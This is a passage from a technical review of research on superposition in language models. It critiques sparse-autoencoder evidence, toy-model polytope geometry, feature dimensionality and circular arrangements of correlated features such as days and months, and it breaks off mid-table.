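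They concluded that their random baselines match trained SAEs, but the closest matches come mainly from the restricted decoder, which is not very random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so each can turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any feature, with a typical overlap of about 0.02. Turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises the overlap to about 0.6. This SAE could therefore learn a lot about the model's features while staying "near" its random start. The versions with fixed directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

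The sparse-probing result is stronger. Korznikov and colleagues used single latents as sparse probes for properties such as the language or topic of a text. At one sparsity setting, the SAE with a fixed random decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70. They suspect that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance. The same problem makes it hard to compare the best neurons of small and large models.

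### Different seeds, different latents

In the example of formality and friendliness, the data don't determine the directions of the six latents. A second training run could produce the same six latents rotated by 20 degrees and do just as well. If a layer has definite feature directions and the SAE recovers them, separate runs should find the same directions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so they paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer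 of Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30% of latents. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE were not shared with any of the other eight.

Many unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent closest to it in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

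If the model has many more features than the SAE has latents, each run could recover a different sample of real features. Runs with larger SAEs should then agree more, at least once the SAEs have room for most of the features. Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less, so if this explanation is right, even the largest SAEs they trained were far too small. There may instead be many equally good ways to divide the activations, as in the two-feature plane. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view and describe the latents as a useful decomposition, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

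The disagreement also depends on the method. SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with a sparsity penalty, found that runs shared more than 90% of their latents. Even high agreement would be only modest evidence of superposition, since separate runs could agree on any strong pattern in the data.

### Absorption and latents that never fire

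A latent can also appear to represent a feature but fail to activate when the feature is present. Chanin and colleagues reported this in 2024 and called it absorption. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general latent for words that start with L, which may stay off for "lion" when there is also a specific latent for that token.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. If the SAE uses a separate latent for each, their activations add up to 2. If it instead gives the "lion" latent a direction that combines both, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the same vector. The "starts with L" latent then has to stay off for "lion". According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem.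 A researcher who used the "starts with L" latent to find all words that start with L would therefore miss some without knowing it.

The opposite problem arises when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no amount of training on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. In both cases, the latents reflect what gives the SAE the lowest training loss, which may differ from what the language model represents.

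In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Abdessalem Bal tested whether latents that match a feature's direction also respond to the feature. He used the toy network with 22 stored features and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. He then presented each feature alone and measured how much the network's output changed when he set the matched latent to zero, which had no effect if the latent never fired for that feature.

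The abstract misleadingly reports that up to 77% of recovered features had no effect on the output when their latents were removed. The 77% is 17 of 22 features in a poor SAE, and most of these did not reach 0.90 in the first place. In a rerun with fixed settings, removing the latents had no effect for 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one.

In both cases in the good SAE, the feature was stored as the opposite of another along one dimension, like the pairs in the toy model. The latent matched to it pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction, with an absolute similarity of 0.9997 or 0.9998, so it fired only for the other feature in the pair. Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for both features, which makes the failure a consequence of superposition.

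I doubt this explanation. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE with only one latent for a pair could not reconstruct the second feature. Leaving out two features, each active 5% of the time with directions of length about 1, would add roughly 0.033 to the squared error, but the average error of SAEs of this kind was 0.011. Other latents must be firing for these features, probably ones that point the right way but match slightly less closely. The audit would overlook them because it keeps only the best match regardless of sign. Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. Only 7 matched a latent at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those 7 latents never fired for its concept. The audit is a good reason to check whether a latent fires when its feature is present, but it is a weak basis for estimating how often latents fail.

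### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE that explains 65% of the variance leaves 35% unexplained. The missing part could consist of rare features that the SAE has no latents for, which would fit the superposition hypothesis. It could also contain features that are not directions, or activation strength that the sparsity penalty has removed from active latents. The error alone doesn't reveal its cause, so both supporters and critics of superposition can explain it.

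A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered the network's features either. In Bal's toy network, an SAE that allowed 4 active latents recovered all 22 features with an error of 0.011. One that allowed 13 reduced the error to 0.0003 but recovered only 11% of the features. The extra active latents let the second SAE reconstruct the activations more accurately using directions that matched none of the stored features.

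### The case for SAEs

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found that the latents were easier to interpret than the layer's neurons. Interpretability scores also distinguished between trained and random one-layer models, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. The comparison with neurons is good evidence that neurons are not the best units for describing the layer. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because latents would also be easier to interpret if the layer had no more features than neurons but represented them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

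Interventions provide evidence that latents affect the model's behaviour. The Anthropic team could alter a latent's activation in Claude 3 Sonnet and change the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their interpretation of the latent. Some latents, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to images of the same things they responded to in text, although the SAE was trained only on text. The sparsity penalty seems unlikely to produce this match, so the language model itself probably represents the text and images in similar ways. However, intervening on a direction would work just as well if the model had only as many features as dimensions.

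Experiments with planted features, whose directions are known, show that SAEs can find features in superposition when they exist. In a toy test by Heap and colleagues, SAEs recovered the planted features almost perfectly within a certain range of sparsity penalties. Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic, very uneven frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, and almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

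This test may be harsher than the conditions in a language model. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover *k* active features out of *n* scales as *k* log(*n*/*k*). For 20 active features out of 3,200, this formula gives about 101, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. For 160 out of 73,728, the numbers in the Gemma experiment, it gives about 980, well below the layer's 2,304 dimensions. The formula has an unknown constant, so it doesn't give the exact point where recovery fails, but the planted features are much more crowded. However, they switch on independently, and the correlations in real text would probably make recovery harder.

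The circularity argument doesn't make SAEs useless as evidence, because an instrument that assumes a theory can still give results that count against it. In Heap and colleagues' noise control, the SAEs often explained much less of the variance, and the descriptions of their latents scored near chance. Their success on ordinary text therefore depends on real structure in the activations, even if much of that structure comes from the text. Absorption, one of the ways SAEs fail, suggests that some features are nested inside others, unlike the toy model's independent features. Hindupur and colleagues used the blind spots of existing SAEs to work out what a better one would need.

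### What makes a test independent

A test is independent of these assumptions if its method doesn't guarantee the result that superposition predicts. One way to design such a test is to use features defined in advance, such as planted directions, tokens or compound words. Researchers then know the number of features before training an SAE and can see when a method misses them. However, they have no such list for most of what a language model represents.

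A sparse probe is trained on labels that a person supplies, so it can fail to find a feature, whereas an SAE always returns latents. Labels also let researchers check whether an SAE latent fires whenever its feature is present, which would expose absorption. However, probes can't show how many features the model has beyond the labeled ones.

Random-weight baselines separate what the model has learned from what the text and architecture already provide. Heap and colleagues' results suggest comparing the kinds of latents as well as their average scores, since abstract latents distinguished trained models from random-weight ones. The restricted decoders of Korznikov and colleagues show that baselines need scrutiny too.

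Predictions about loss can be tested without interpretation. The MIT team's test of how loss falls with width required no labels or latents. The predicted decline in loss differed clearly between strong and weak superposition, and the measured losses could have matched either prediction or neither.

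## Regular polytopes in the toy model and feature arrangements in language models

A language model's loss can show that its features are crowded without showing how their directions are arranged. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues read the directions from the weights and found regular shapes such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. These are polytopes, which generalise polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions. If such shapes also occurred in language models, researchers would know a lot about where to look for features.

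### Directions that repel one another

Suppose that all features are equally dense, equally important and independent, and that the network stores some of them at length 1 and drops the rest. With zero bias, the earlier formula for the loss on inputs with one active feature then depends on the arrangement only through the interference:

Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> ReLU(*W<sub>i</sub>* · *W<sub>j</sub>*)²

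Vectors of length 1 are points on a sphere, and this sum grows as the points move closer together. Elhage and colleagues compared minimizing it to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere. Unlike electrons, two feature directions stop repelling each other once they are at least 90 degrees apart, because the ReLU removes negative interference.

On inputs with one active feature, three directions in a plane at 0, 90 and 225 degrees would do as well as an equilateral triangle. The triangle does better when two features are active, because a negative overlap between them weakens both readings and the error grows roughly with the square of the overlap. The three squared overlaps add up to 0.75 for the triangle and 1 for the other arrangement.

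In *m* dimensions, at most 2*m* directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and the only way to fit that many is with *m* opposite pairs at right angles to one another. This limit probably explains a plateau in the main experiment, which had 400 features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the average number of dimensions per stored feature fell from 1 to 1/2 and stayed there over a wide range of densities. At 1/2 the network stores 60 features, and a 61st would force at least one pair to overlap positively.

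### Feature dimensionality

To see what individual features were doing, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature *i* as

*D<sub>i</sub>* = |*W<sub>i</sub>*|² / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* · *W<sub>j</sub>*)²

where *Ŵ<sub>i</sub>* is *W<sub>i</sub>* scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including *i* itself, points along the same line. A feature with a dimension to itself has *D<sub>i</sub>* = 1, and a feature that the network drops has *D<sub>i</sub>* = 0.

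In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more at 144 degrees. The lengths are equal and cancel, which leaves

*D* = 1 / (1 + 2 cos² 72° + 2 cos² 144°) = 1 / (1 + 0.191 + 1.309) = 2/5

Five features share two dimensions, so each has two fifths of one. The same rule holds whenever *k* features spread evenly over *d* dimensions: each gets *d*/*k*. When the team plotted *D<sub>i</sub>* for every feature at many densities, the points gathered at 0 and at five other values:

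| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | *D<sub>i</sub>* | Overlaps between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | All −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | All −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Some positive, up to about 0.33 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees, and it solves the Thomson problem for eight electrons. A cube would also give each feature a dimensionality of 3/8, so dimensionality alone doesn't identify the shape. The cube has more positive interference. When one feature is active at strength 1, the squared errors on the other readings sum to 0.33 for the cube and about 0.26 for the antiprism.

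### Why large arrangements split into small ones

All these shapes fit into three dimensions or fewer, although the layer had 30. The solution of the Thomson problem for five electrons may help explain why. It is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. If its five features shared three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5. The team found 2/3 for the features in the triangle and 1/2 for those at the poles, because the poles form an opposite pair at right angles to the triangle. The bipyramid is therefore two smaller arrangements that don't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the best arrangements in many dimensions are often such combinations, which mathematicians call tegum products.

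If *n* features of unit length are spread evenly over *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one feature with the others add up to *n*/*m* − 1, whatever the arrangement, so splitting doesn't reduce the total. With 60 features in 30 dimensions, the sum is 1. If the features form opposite pairs, each feature's overlap with its partner accounts for the whole sum. If a feature overlapped equally with all 59 others, each overlap would be about 0.13 in size.

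The two options differ in how often interference causes an error. At a density of 0.05, a feature's partner is active 5% of the time, while at least one of 59 other features is active 95% of the time. The partner's overlap is negative, but about half of the 59 small overlaps would be positive, and a ReLU alone can't remove positive interference.

This advantage disappears when the features are very sparse and very crowded. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal trained networks with 160 features in 20 dimensions at a density of 0.01. Every feature had a substantial length (|*W<sub>i</sub>*|² was about 1.40) and overlapped slightly with very many others. Bal reports a dimensionality of about 0.08, but his formula does not scale *W<sub>i</sub>* to length 1. Correcting for that gives about 0.11, close to the 1/8 each feature would have if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions evenly.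 The networks therefore used nearly all of their capacity without forming pairs or pentagons.

### What uneven features do to a pentagon

Features in a language model surely differ in density and importance, so Elhage and colleagues also examined what happens when one feature differs from the rest. They started with five features in two dimensions at a density of 0.05, which form a regular pentagon, and then changed the density of one.

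The other four features moved away from that feature as it became denser and closer as it became sparser. Below a certain density the pentagon collapsed. The sparse feature's vector shrank to zero, and the other four formed two opposite pairs at right angles. The total dimensionality is 2 both before and after the collapse, since five features at 2/5 each and four at 1/2 each both add up to 2. The change was abrupt because the loss curves of the two arrangements cross, as in the phase diagrams.

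The team took this as a sign that uneven superposition is a distorted version of the regular kind, with occasional jumps between shapes. The evidence is one small example, and it was hard to obtain. Training in two dimensions often ended in a poor arrangement, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best result. A large model trains only once, so it might not reach the best shape even where a regular one exists. Correlations between features distort the shapes further and can replace them with clusters and circles.

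### A theory of the orthogonal groups

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) derives the split into separate groups from the observation that toy networks usually use almost all their capacity. The researchers trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 equally important features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In nearly all of them, the dimensionalities of the features added up to about *m*, the width of the layer, which the sum can never exceed.

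The theory uses the matrix *F* = *WW*<sup>T</sup>, which records how much of the features' total length lies along each direction in the layer. The theory proves that if the dimensionalities add up to exactly *m*, every feature direction is an eigenvector of *F*, meaning that *F* changes its length but not its direction. Eigenvectors of *F* with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so the features fall into groups, one for each eigenvalue, and features in different groups don't interfere.

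Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. The eigenvalue is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair. For features of length 1, the dimensionality is one divided by the eigenvalue, which again gives 2/3 and 1/2. The matrix *F* does not depend on the order of the features, so researchers can find the groups without knowing which features belong together.

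The theorem doesn't explain why the groups are small, since a single arrangement of 160 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions also satisfies it, with one eigenvalue and one group. Full capacity is also weak evidence when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For 1,024 random directions in 16 dimensions, the dimensionalities add up to about 99% of the maximum without any training. In 512 dimensions, the same number of random directions reaches only about 67%, so full capacity is informative mainly for the wider networks.

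None of the studies in this section reports feature dimensionality for a language model. Ivanov and colleagues verified full capacity only in toy models, and say that nobody had yet directly measured whether features in larger models each lie in a single eigenspace. They add that their toy results are unusually clean because the network is an autoencoder, whose training depends only on the overlaps between its feature directions.

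### The arrangement of latents in Gemma

The closest thing to a search for feature geometry in a language model uses the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders, though it is uncertain whether their latents are features. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied latents from Gemma-2-2B at three scales.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms and trapezoids. For example, if one direction turns a country into its capital, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. They computed the differences between all pairs of latents and grouped similar ones. The first search found "mostly noise". To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for pairs of related words and found that properties unrelated to the relation, such as word length, were distorting the shapes.

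Projecting the activations onto the directions that best separated one relation from another made the shapes much clearer. The improvement is suggestive, but it comes partly from the method, which chooses the directions that make each group of word pairs as tight as possible. The result also doesn't bear on the toy model's polytopes, because a parallelogram forms when several concepts share simpler components, such as "royal" and "female", while a pentagon forms when unrelated features are packed into fewer dimensions than there are features.

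At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether latents that are active in the same stretches of text also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and grouped about 16,000 latents solely by which ones occurred together. One group was active mainly on code and mathematics. A classifier predicted a latent's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions. The association is therefore very unlikely to be chance, though this figure doesn't measure its strength. The toy model with independent features would show no such association.

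The toy model can be compared most directly with language models at the largest scale. When identical features spread evenly, no direction in the layer is much more crowded than another. For the arrangements in the table, with feature vectors of length 1, the eigenvalues of *F* range from 4/3 to 8/3, a factor of two. In layer 12 of Gemma, the variance of the latents along successive axes fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.47 over the first 100 axes, so the first axis had about nine times the variance of the hundredth. The exponent was smaller in layers 0 and 24, where the ratio was about three.

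Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the theory does not explain findings like these. Superposition requires only that feature directions be nearly orthogonal, and any such set would do. Researchers who map the latents find neighbourhoods of related concepts, whereas the maps would look like random noise if near-orthogonality were the only constraint. The post leaves open whether a future theory would add to superposition or replace it. Unlike the general hypothesis, the toy model also predicts how features are arranged, so these maps can contradict it.

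### Categories as simplices

A second line of work did find polytopes in language models. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) examined Gemma and LLaMA-3 using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a dog is a kind of mammal.

Park and colleagues worked with the token vectors of the unembedding matrix. For each concept, they looked for a vector that makes the concept more likely when added to the model's final activation, without changing anything else. Adding the "animal" vector should raise the scores of "dog" and "lizard" equally, since otherwise it would also change which animal the model expects. The vector must therefore have the same dot product with the token vector of every animal word. Moving from "animal" to the narrower "mammal" should not change the model's overall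 preference for animals, so the difference between those two vectors should be at right angles to the "animal" vector. They reported this pattern across the WordNet hierarchy in Gemma-2B.

For a category with several members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, they took the smallest convex shape containing the members' vectors. Under a condition on which probabilities the model can express, they proved that this shape is a simplex with *k* − 1 dimensions when the category has *k* members, so three members form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

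These are the same names as in the toy model, but they describe something different. Any k+1 points form a simplex if they don't fit into fewer than k dimensions, so any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, however lopsided. The toy model's triangle has equal sides and is centred on the origin because three features have to share two dimensions. In Park's account, four kinds of animal take up four dimensions, one for the shared "animal" component and three for the differences between them, so superposition plays no part in the shape.

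Even a regular simplex in a language model would not prove crowding. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work on neural collapse, in which an image classifier's final-layer representations of the categories converge to the corners of a simplex. Later theoretical studies extended the idea to next-token prediction. This kind of simplex arises from the pressure to tell categories apart, and it can form when there are plenty of dimensions.

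### Random vectors and the same shapes

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that Park's results are "trivially true" in high-dimensional spaces. In one control, random, meaningless categories of words also formed simplices. In another, which replaced the trained unembedding matrix with an untrained random one, animal categories still formed polytopes, and the concept vectors still showed the right angles that were supposed to encode hierarchy.

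The simplices are the easier result to explain. Four random points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never lie in one plane, so four unrelated words such as "stapler", "Tuesday", "mauve" and "gravel" would form a tetrahedron just as four kinds of animal would.

The right angles also arise by chance, as a simplified version of the method shows. Suppose that every token vector is random with length 1, so that any two are nearly at right angles, and that a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Let *A* be the average for 100 animal words and *M* the average for the 25 of them that are mammals. Each word's dot product with itself is 1 and with any other word about 0, so

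*A* · *A* = 100/100² = 0.01

*A* · *M* = 25/(100 × 25) = 0.01

The dot product of *A* with *M* − *A* is therefore about zero, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to "animal". Each animal word also has the same dot product with *A*, 0.01. The cosine similarity of *A* and *M* is 0.5, so related concepts look similar only because they share words. Park and colleagues compared such similarities with shuffled vectors, but shuffling vectors among concepts would not rule out this effect.

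The method also whitens the token vectors before measuring them, rescaling the space so that the vectors are spread equally in all directions. Whitening has a theoretical motivation, but it erases differences in crowding like those Li and colleagues found, and it makes trained token vectors look more like random ones.

The objection removes the evidence from the simplices and weakens the evidence from the right angles, but it does not show that Park's theory is false. A better test would use words that played no part in estimating the vector. With random token vectors, a new animal word would have a dot product of about 0 with *A*, not 0.01. If the model has learned a general "animal" direction, the new word should have roughly the same dot product as the other animal words. Even learned structure could have a simple origin. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word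 Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry of hierarchies to which words appear together.

### Contradicted, not observed or not testable

The prediction that most features sit in the toy model's small polytopes fails for token vectors because there are too many tokens per dimension. The most crowded shape in the table has eight features in three dimensions, or 2.7 per dimension, while Llama 2 7B has about eight tokens per dimension. Since dimensionalities can't add up to more than the width, its tokens have an average dimensionality of at most about 1/8. A few could form pentagons, but only if the others had an even lower average. The toy model doesn't predict pentagons at this ratio of features to dimensions either, since Bal's networks spread their overlaps over many features at the same ratio.

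To the extent that Gemma's latents reflect its features, their uneven spread contradicts the toy model with identical, independent features. Elhage and colleagues expected that simplified version to fail in practice. Their looser claim that real arrangements are distorted polytopes is much harder to refute, because they set no limit on the distortion.

Researchers have not observed small groups of features in language models that form regular polytopes, with the groups at right angles to one another. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have found circles and clusters instead, and they attribute the difference to correlated features. This is a fair summary of the reported findings, but those findings don't come from searches for polytopes. Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms, and Park's team searched for the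 shapes of categories.

Opposite pairs would be a good place to start such a search. Among 16,000 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the one most nearly opposite to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about −0.08 with it. Opposite pairs (−1), triangles (−0.5) and tetrahedra (−0.33) would therefore be obvious. Finding none would count against the toy geometry, though they could also be absent because the autoencoder had missed or merged some features.

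Researchers cannot test whether a layer's complete set of features forms polytopes without a list of those features, because each feature's dimensionality depends on all the others. If a researcher had found only three features of a pentagon, one of them could appear to have a dimensionality of 0.84 or 0.43, depending on which two were missing. Extra latents cause the opposite error by making dimensionality appear too low. If an autoencoder splits a feature that has its own dimension into two nearly parallel latents, each gets a dimensionality of about 1/2, the same as each of two features that point in opposite directions.

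Feature dimensionality is also hard to compare between the toy model and a language model, because it depends on the relative lengths of feature vectors. In the toy model, activations run from 0 to 1, so a vector's length shows how strongly the network stores the feature. In a language model, activations have no fixed scale, and doubling a feature's vector while halving its activations gives the same product. The measured dimensionality would therefore depend on the scale the researcher chose.

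The toy model also reads each feature along the direction that writes it, whereas writing directions in a language model may overlap heavily. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that two features can be perfectly readable even if these directions are almost parallel. For example, a layer could write them as (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and read them with (1, −100) and (0, 100). Each reading vector gives exactly 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. The paper also proves that different features must be nearly at right angles if all the writing and reading vectors have lengths near 1. The linear representation hypothesis alone therefore does not constrain the angles between features, and any prediction about them needs an extra assumption about how large the model's weights and activations can be.

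## Correlated features: clusters, circles and curved feature sets

The toy model's polytopes form when features activate independently, but properties of real text rarely occur independently. A passage that mentions December often mentions Christmas too, and a word that names Monday can't also name Tuesday. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks on features that tend to occur together or exclude each other, and the arrangements changed.

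### Correlated features in the toy model

"Toy Models of Superposition" made features correlated by using one random draw to decide whether a whole set was active, while each feature's strength stayed independent of the others. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time. The first networks had two hidden dimensions, so every feature direction could be plotted.

Correlated features were at right angles to one another when the network had enough dimensions, which avoids interference. With fewer dimensions, they pointed in similar directions. With fewer still, the network merged them, storing their sum along one direction and losing the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tended to point in opposite directions.

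A small calculation shows why. It assumes that two equally important features must share one dimension and that their strengths are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and it ignores the bias. The table gives the average squared error, summed over both features, on inputs where at least one is active.

| Arrangement | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|
| Store one, drop the other | 0.33 | 0.17 |
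| Opposite directions | 0.33 | 0 |
| Same direction (merged) | 0.08 | 0.17 |

When the features always occur together, merging them leaves a quarter as much error as the alternatives, for the same reason as in McGrath's "confused feature" regime. When they never occur together, giving them opposite directions represents them exactly.

In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, although the layer as a whole was in superposition. If language models arranged their features this way, researchers could study one kind of text at a time almost as though there were no superposition, and principal component analysis (PCA) would be a sound way to find the features.

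### Related latents in similar directions

Language models seem to place related features close together. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues found clusters of latents with related meanings and similar directions. They called this pattern anisotropic superposition because the directions are concentrated in some regions of the space instead of spread out evenly. Li and colleagues' maps of Gemma's latents show similar crowding.

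Correlation alone doesn't explain all of these clusters. Latents for Einstein and Turing are seldom active on the same token, so they are anticorrelated, and the toy model would push them apart. But the toy model's loss penalizes all confusions alike, whereas a language model can benefit from overlap between features with similar consequences, as with the token vectors for "cats" and "dogs".

The autoencoder may also create clusters itself. If it splits one feature into several latents, their directions will be nearly parallel. It is also likely to cover a two-dimensional feature, such as the plane of formality and friendliness, with many latents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) uses such clusters to search for multidimensional features.

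### Circles for days and months

They first had to define a feature that needs several dimensions, since any two features together fill a plane. Their definition excludes a set of points that splits, after some rotation, into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might. It also excludes a mixture of features that never occur together, such as separate directions for breeds of dog. A set of points that cannot be split in either way counts as irreducible. Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so the team scored how close a set of points comes to each.

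The search grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, three of these groups gave points arranged in a circle in calendar order, one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th on the combined score, the months 28th and the years 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. PCA showed circles in the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B without any autoencoder, so the autoencoder did not create them.

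To find out whether the models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

They then took the activation on the word "Monday", moved its point on the circle to another day's position, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points all over the plane, including ones that no day occupies, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

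The intervention is good evidence that these models read the day from the circle. It is weaker evidence that they do the arithmetic by adding angles, because changing the starting day would change the answer under any method of addition. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Feucht and others that concluded Llama solves such problems with base-10 addition. GPT-2 has the circles but fails the task, so the need to do calendar arithmetic did not produce them.

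### Words that help to reconstruct one another

Prieto and colleagues looked for the cause in the statistics of text. They kept the 2022 network, with its single weight matrix and ReLU, but replaced the artificial inputs with data from Wikipedia. Each input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The words are the features, so the researchers know how many features there are, and the correlations between them come from about 1.6 million blocks.

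In the 2022 account, interference is noise that a network has to keep small or filter out. When features are correlated, interference can also carry information. Suppose a network places the 12 months at 30-degree steps around a circle, each as a vector with a squared length of 1/6. Suppose also that the months a text mentions follow the seasons, so that each month's activity, measured from its average, is the cosine of the angle between that month and the text's time of year. For a text set in December, the reading for December is exactly 1, the same as its activity, with 1/6 coming from December itself and 5/6 from interference. November and January add to the reading because they are active and point in similar directions. June also adds to it because it is less active than average and points the opposite way.

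This arrangement needs only two dimensions, which favours it in narrow layers. It also works with small weights, since the squared lengths of the 12 month directions add up to 2, compared with 12 if each had length 1. In general, the linear solution that PCA gives has a total squared length equal to the number of dimensions, whereas filtering with a ReLU requires a length near 1 for every stored feature. Weight decay therefore pushes a network towards shared directions.

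The team confirmed both effects. With 12 artificial months, networks with fewer than six hidden dimensions arranged the months in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in the opposite pairs seen in the 2022 paper, and with 12 dimensions each month had its own dimension. On the Wikipedia data, a layer of 200 dimensions produced clear clusters of verbs, proper names and sports terms. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the team added weight decay.

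With 1,000 dimensions, the 12 months still formed a circle, as they do in a PCA of the word counts. "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they occur with. "December" therefore helps to reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all 12 months nearly cancel, so a text that lists every month doesn't trigger "Christmas" by mistake. A decoder with no ReLU recovered the months with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, in which features overlap but a linear readout can still recover them.

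The word "Beatles" illustrates both mechanisms. When it is the only active word, the network barely reconstructs it. In real text its *R*² is above 0.5, because words that occur alongside it, such as the surnames of the band's members, raise its output. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word. When related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU keep its output low.

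In a network with 800 dimensions, the team counted 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition, which only a decoder with a ReLU can read. They required an *R*² of at least 0.5, and more than 5,000 words apparently fell below that threshold. The count of 522 is weak evidence of constructive interference, because a word with a dimension almost to itself would pass the linear test just as easily, and frequent words are the most likely to have one. The months' 0.98 has the same weakness, since the team found that the months move towards right angles as the layer widens. Comparing a word's reconstruction alone and in context, as the team did for "Beatles", is a better test.

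Words that the network reconstructed badly (*R*² below 0.3) still landed in sensible clusters. A word's position can come from the words it co-occurs with, even when the network stores very little about the word itself. A sensible cluster in a map of a language model's latents therefore does not guarantee that the model represents its members accurately.

### Presence and value

Correlations can't explain every circle, since small networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, although their training data pair the numbers evenly. For such cases, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. When a network stores two coordinates along two directions, plotting its activations along those directions produces a map, even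 if the features are not in superposition.

They tested this on two tasks. One network added pairs of numbers modulo 113. The other received two of the 1,000 largest cities in the United States and had to pick which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Every pair of cities occurred only once, so no city appeared with any other more often than chance. The easiest solution is to store each city's coordinates and subtract one city's from the other's. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an *R*² of 0.98.

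They then removed parts of the embeddings:

| Embeddings | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on addition |
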